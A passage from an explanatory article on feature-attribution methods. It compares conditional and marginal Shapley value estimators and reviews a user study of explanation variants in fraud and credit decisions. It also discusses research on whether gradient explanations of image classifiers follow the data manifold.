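Training a separate regression for every subset tends to be accurate but slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new dataset immediately. It gave the most accurate Shapley values in most of their tests. When the explained model had abrupt steps, methods based on decision trees did slightly better but took much longer. Methods that assume normally distributed features also did very well on normally distributed data, but their accuracy dropped notably on other data.

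These tests used few enough features to include every subset. For larger problems, software has to sample subsets. Jullum and colleagues report that an improved weighting of the sampled subsets matches the standard method's accuracy with 5% to 50% as many subsets.

It is harder to know how far to trust a given estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that neither *shapr* nor *xplainfi*, another package, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs on a diabetes dataset agreed on the three most important features 84% of the time with conditional values and 77% with marginal ones. The difference may come from the settings, since the conditional estimates used 1,000 random draws and the marginal ones used 100 background samples. Agreement between runs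 also doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

Lee and colleagues tested accuracy directly with a model much like B. The model returns 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for the rest, but it adds an arbitrary amount when the combination of age and life stage is impossible. The researchers increased this amount step by step.

| Method | Subsets that produced impossible combinations |
|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | 31.8% |
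| ManifoldShap (stays on an estimated manifold) | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap (enforces rules from the database) | 0% |

As the added amount grew, standard SHAP ranked life stage above age more often. Conditional SHAP and ManifoldShap were less affected but still put life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap always put age first. Lee and colleagues treat this as the right answer because predictions for real applicants depend only on age.

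However, even perfect conditional values would not always put age first. If life stages are bands of ages, as in Lee and colleagues' example table, everyone in the "older" band is over 50. Either feature alone then determines the prediction, so the two conditional values are equal. A tiny estimation error could put life stage first, so some of the apparent failures may come from how conditional values are defined more than from poor estimates.

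### Do people decide better with explanations?

We can't determine mathematically which version helps the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Shapley variants with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The study recorded 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

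The table gives odds ratios for four of the variants. A ratio of 1 for accuracy or confidence means no difference from showing no explanation. A ratio of 1 for clarity means no difference from the average over all explanations.

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each missing feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
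| Missing features set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No variant reliably improved participants' accuracy. Conditional values raised their confidence the most, which is a concern if their decisions don't improve. Participants found explanations clearest when the method drew each missing feature separately. This variant also breaks the dependence among the missing features, so it creates even more impossible inputs than the usual marginal version. Explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features did not make people more confident, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

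The accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For conditional values, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. For someone who is right 70% of the time without an explanation, that means an accuracy between 61% and 77% with one.

Participants also saw fast approximations instead of exact values. The approximation's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 63% of the time for conditional values, compared with 80% for marginal values. The study is therefore a better test of conditional values computed in milliseconds, as a fraud team would need, than of conditional values in general.

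### Gradients and the manifold

Many explanations of image models use the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, which measures how a slight change in each pixel affects the output. Displayed as a picture, a gradient often looks like noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that gradient explanations make more sense to people the more closely they follow the data manifold.

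At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look realistic. For a photograph of a cup on a turntable, one such direction corresponds to a slight turn of the cup. Bordt and colleagues split each explanation $E$ into a part within the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, and measured the fraction

$$\frac{\lVert \operatorname{proj}_T E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert},$$

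which is 1 if $E$ lies entirely in the tangent space $T$ and 0 if it is at right angles to it. Suppose the two features of models A and B could take any value, as long as they were equal. The tangent space would then be the direction (1, 1). The gradient of A is (1, 0) and that of B is (11, −10). The part along the manifold is (0.5, 0.5) for both, but it makes up a fraction of 0.71 for A and only 0.05 for B.

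Nobody knows the exact tangent space of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues made images whose tangent space they could compute. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. They used its decoder to generate new digits from 10 numbers each, and differentiated the decoder to get the tangent space at every image. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits and examined its gradients. For more complicated images, including chest X-rays and photographs of retinas, they used reconstructions of the originals and estimated the tangent space.

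The digits had 1,024 pixels and a 10-dimensional manifold, so even a random direction would have a fraction of about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx0.1$.

| Explanation of the digit classifier | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.31 |
| Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | 0.40 |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 |

A fraction of 0.31 means that only about 10% of the ordinary gradient's squared length lay along the manifold. The rest corresponded to changes that would not produce realistic digits. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered slightly to mislead it, raised the fraction on all four datasets where the researchers tried it.

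In a user study, people compared pairs of pictures without being told that the pictures were explanations. In 600 comparisons between the part of an explanation in the tangent space and the part perpendicular to it, they judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and the perpendicular part more structured 0 times. Between two complete explanations of the same digit, they chose the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space 315 times and the other 143 times. For small colour photographs, they judged that the gradient multiplied by the pixel values highlighted the object better 217 times, and that the plain gradient did 36 times.

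This is good evidence about how explanations look, but nobody tested whether participants understood the classifier better. Multiplying by the pixel values can also make an explanation resemble the image regardless of what the model has learned. For instance, it sets every attribution on a black background to zero.

Bordt and colleagues say that following the manifold is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. If a photograph contains a second object irrelevant to the classification, the tangent space includes changes to that object too.

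Bordt and colleagues also prove that good predictions don't guarantee gradients that follow the manifold. In their example, a classifier makes no errors on new data, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for almost half of the inputs and at right angles to it for almost all the others. In their experiments, gradients moved towards the tangent space early in training and away from it as the network fitted the labels more closely. This early movement occurred even with random labels, so part of it must come from the images alone. They don't know whether a better architecture would keep gradients on the manifold or whether this is a harder problem than classification.

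Leaving out the part at right angles is also debatable. Bordt and colleagues argue that this part isn't an explanation, even if the model responds to it strongly. But for model B, it shows that the output would change sharply if the two features ever differed, which a developer would want to know before relying on the model.
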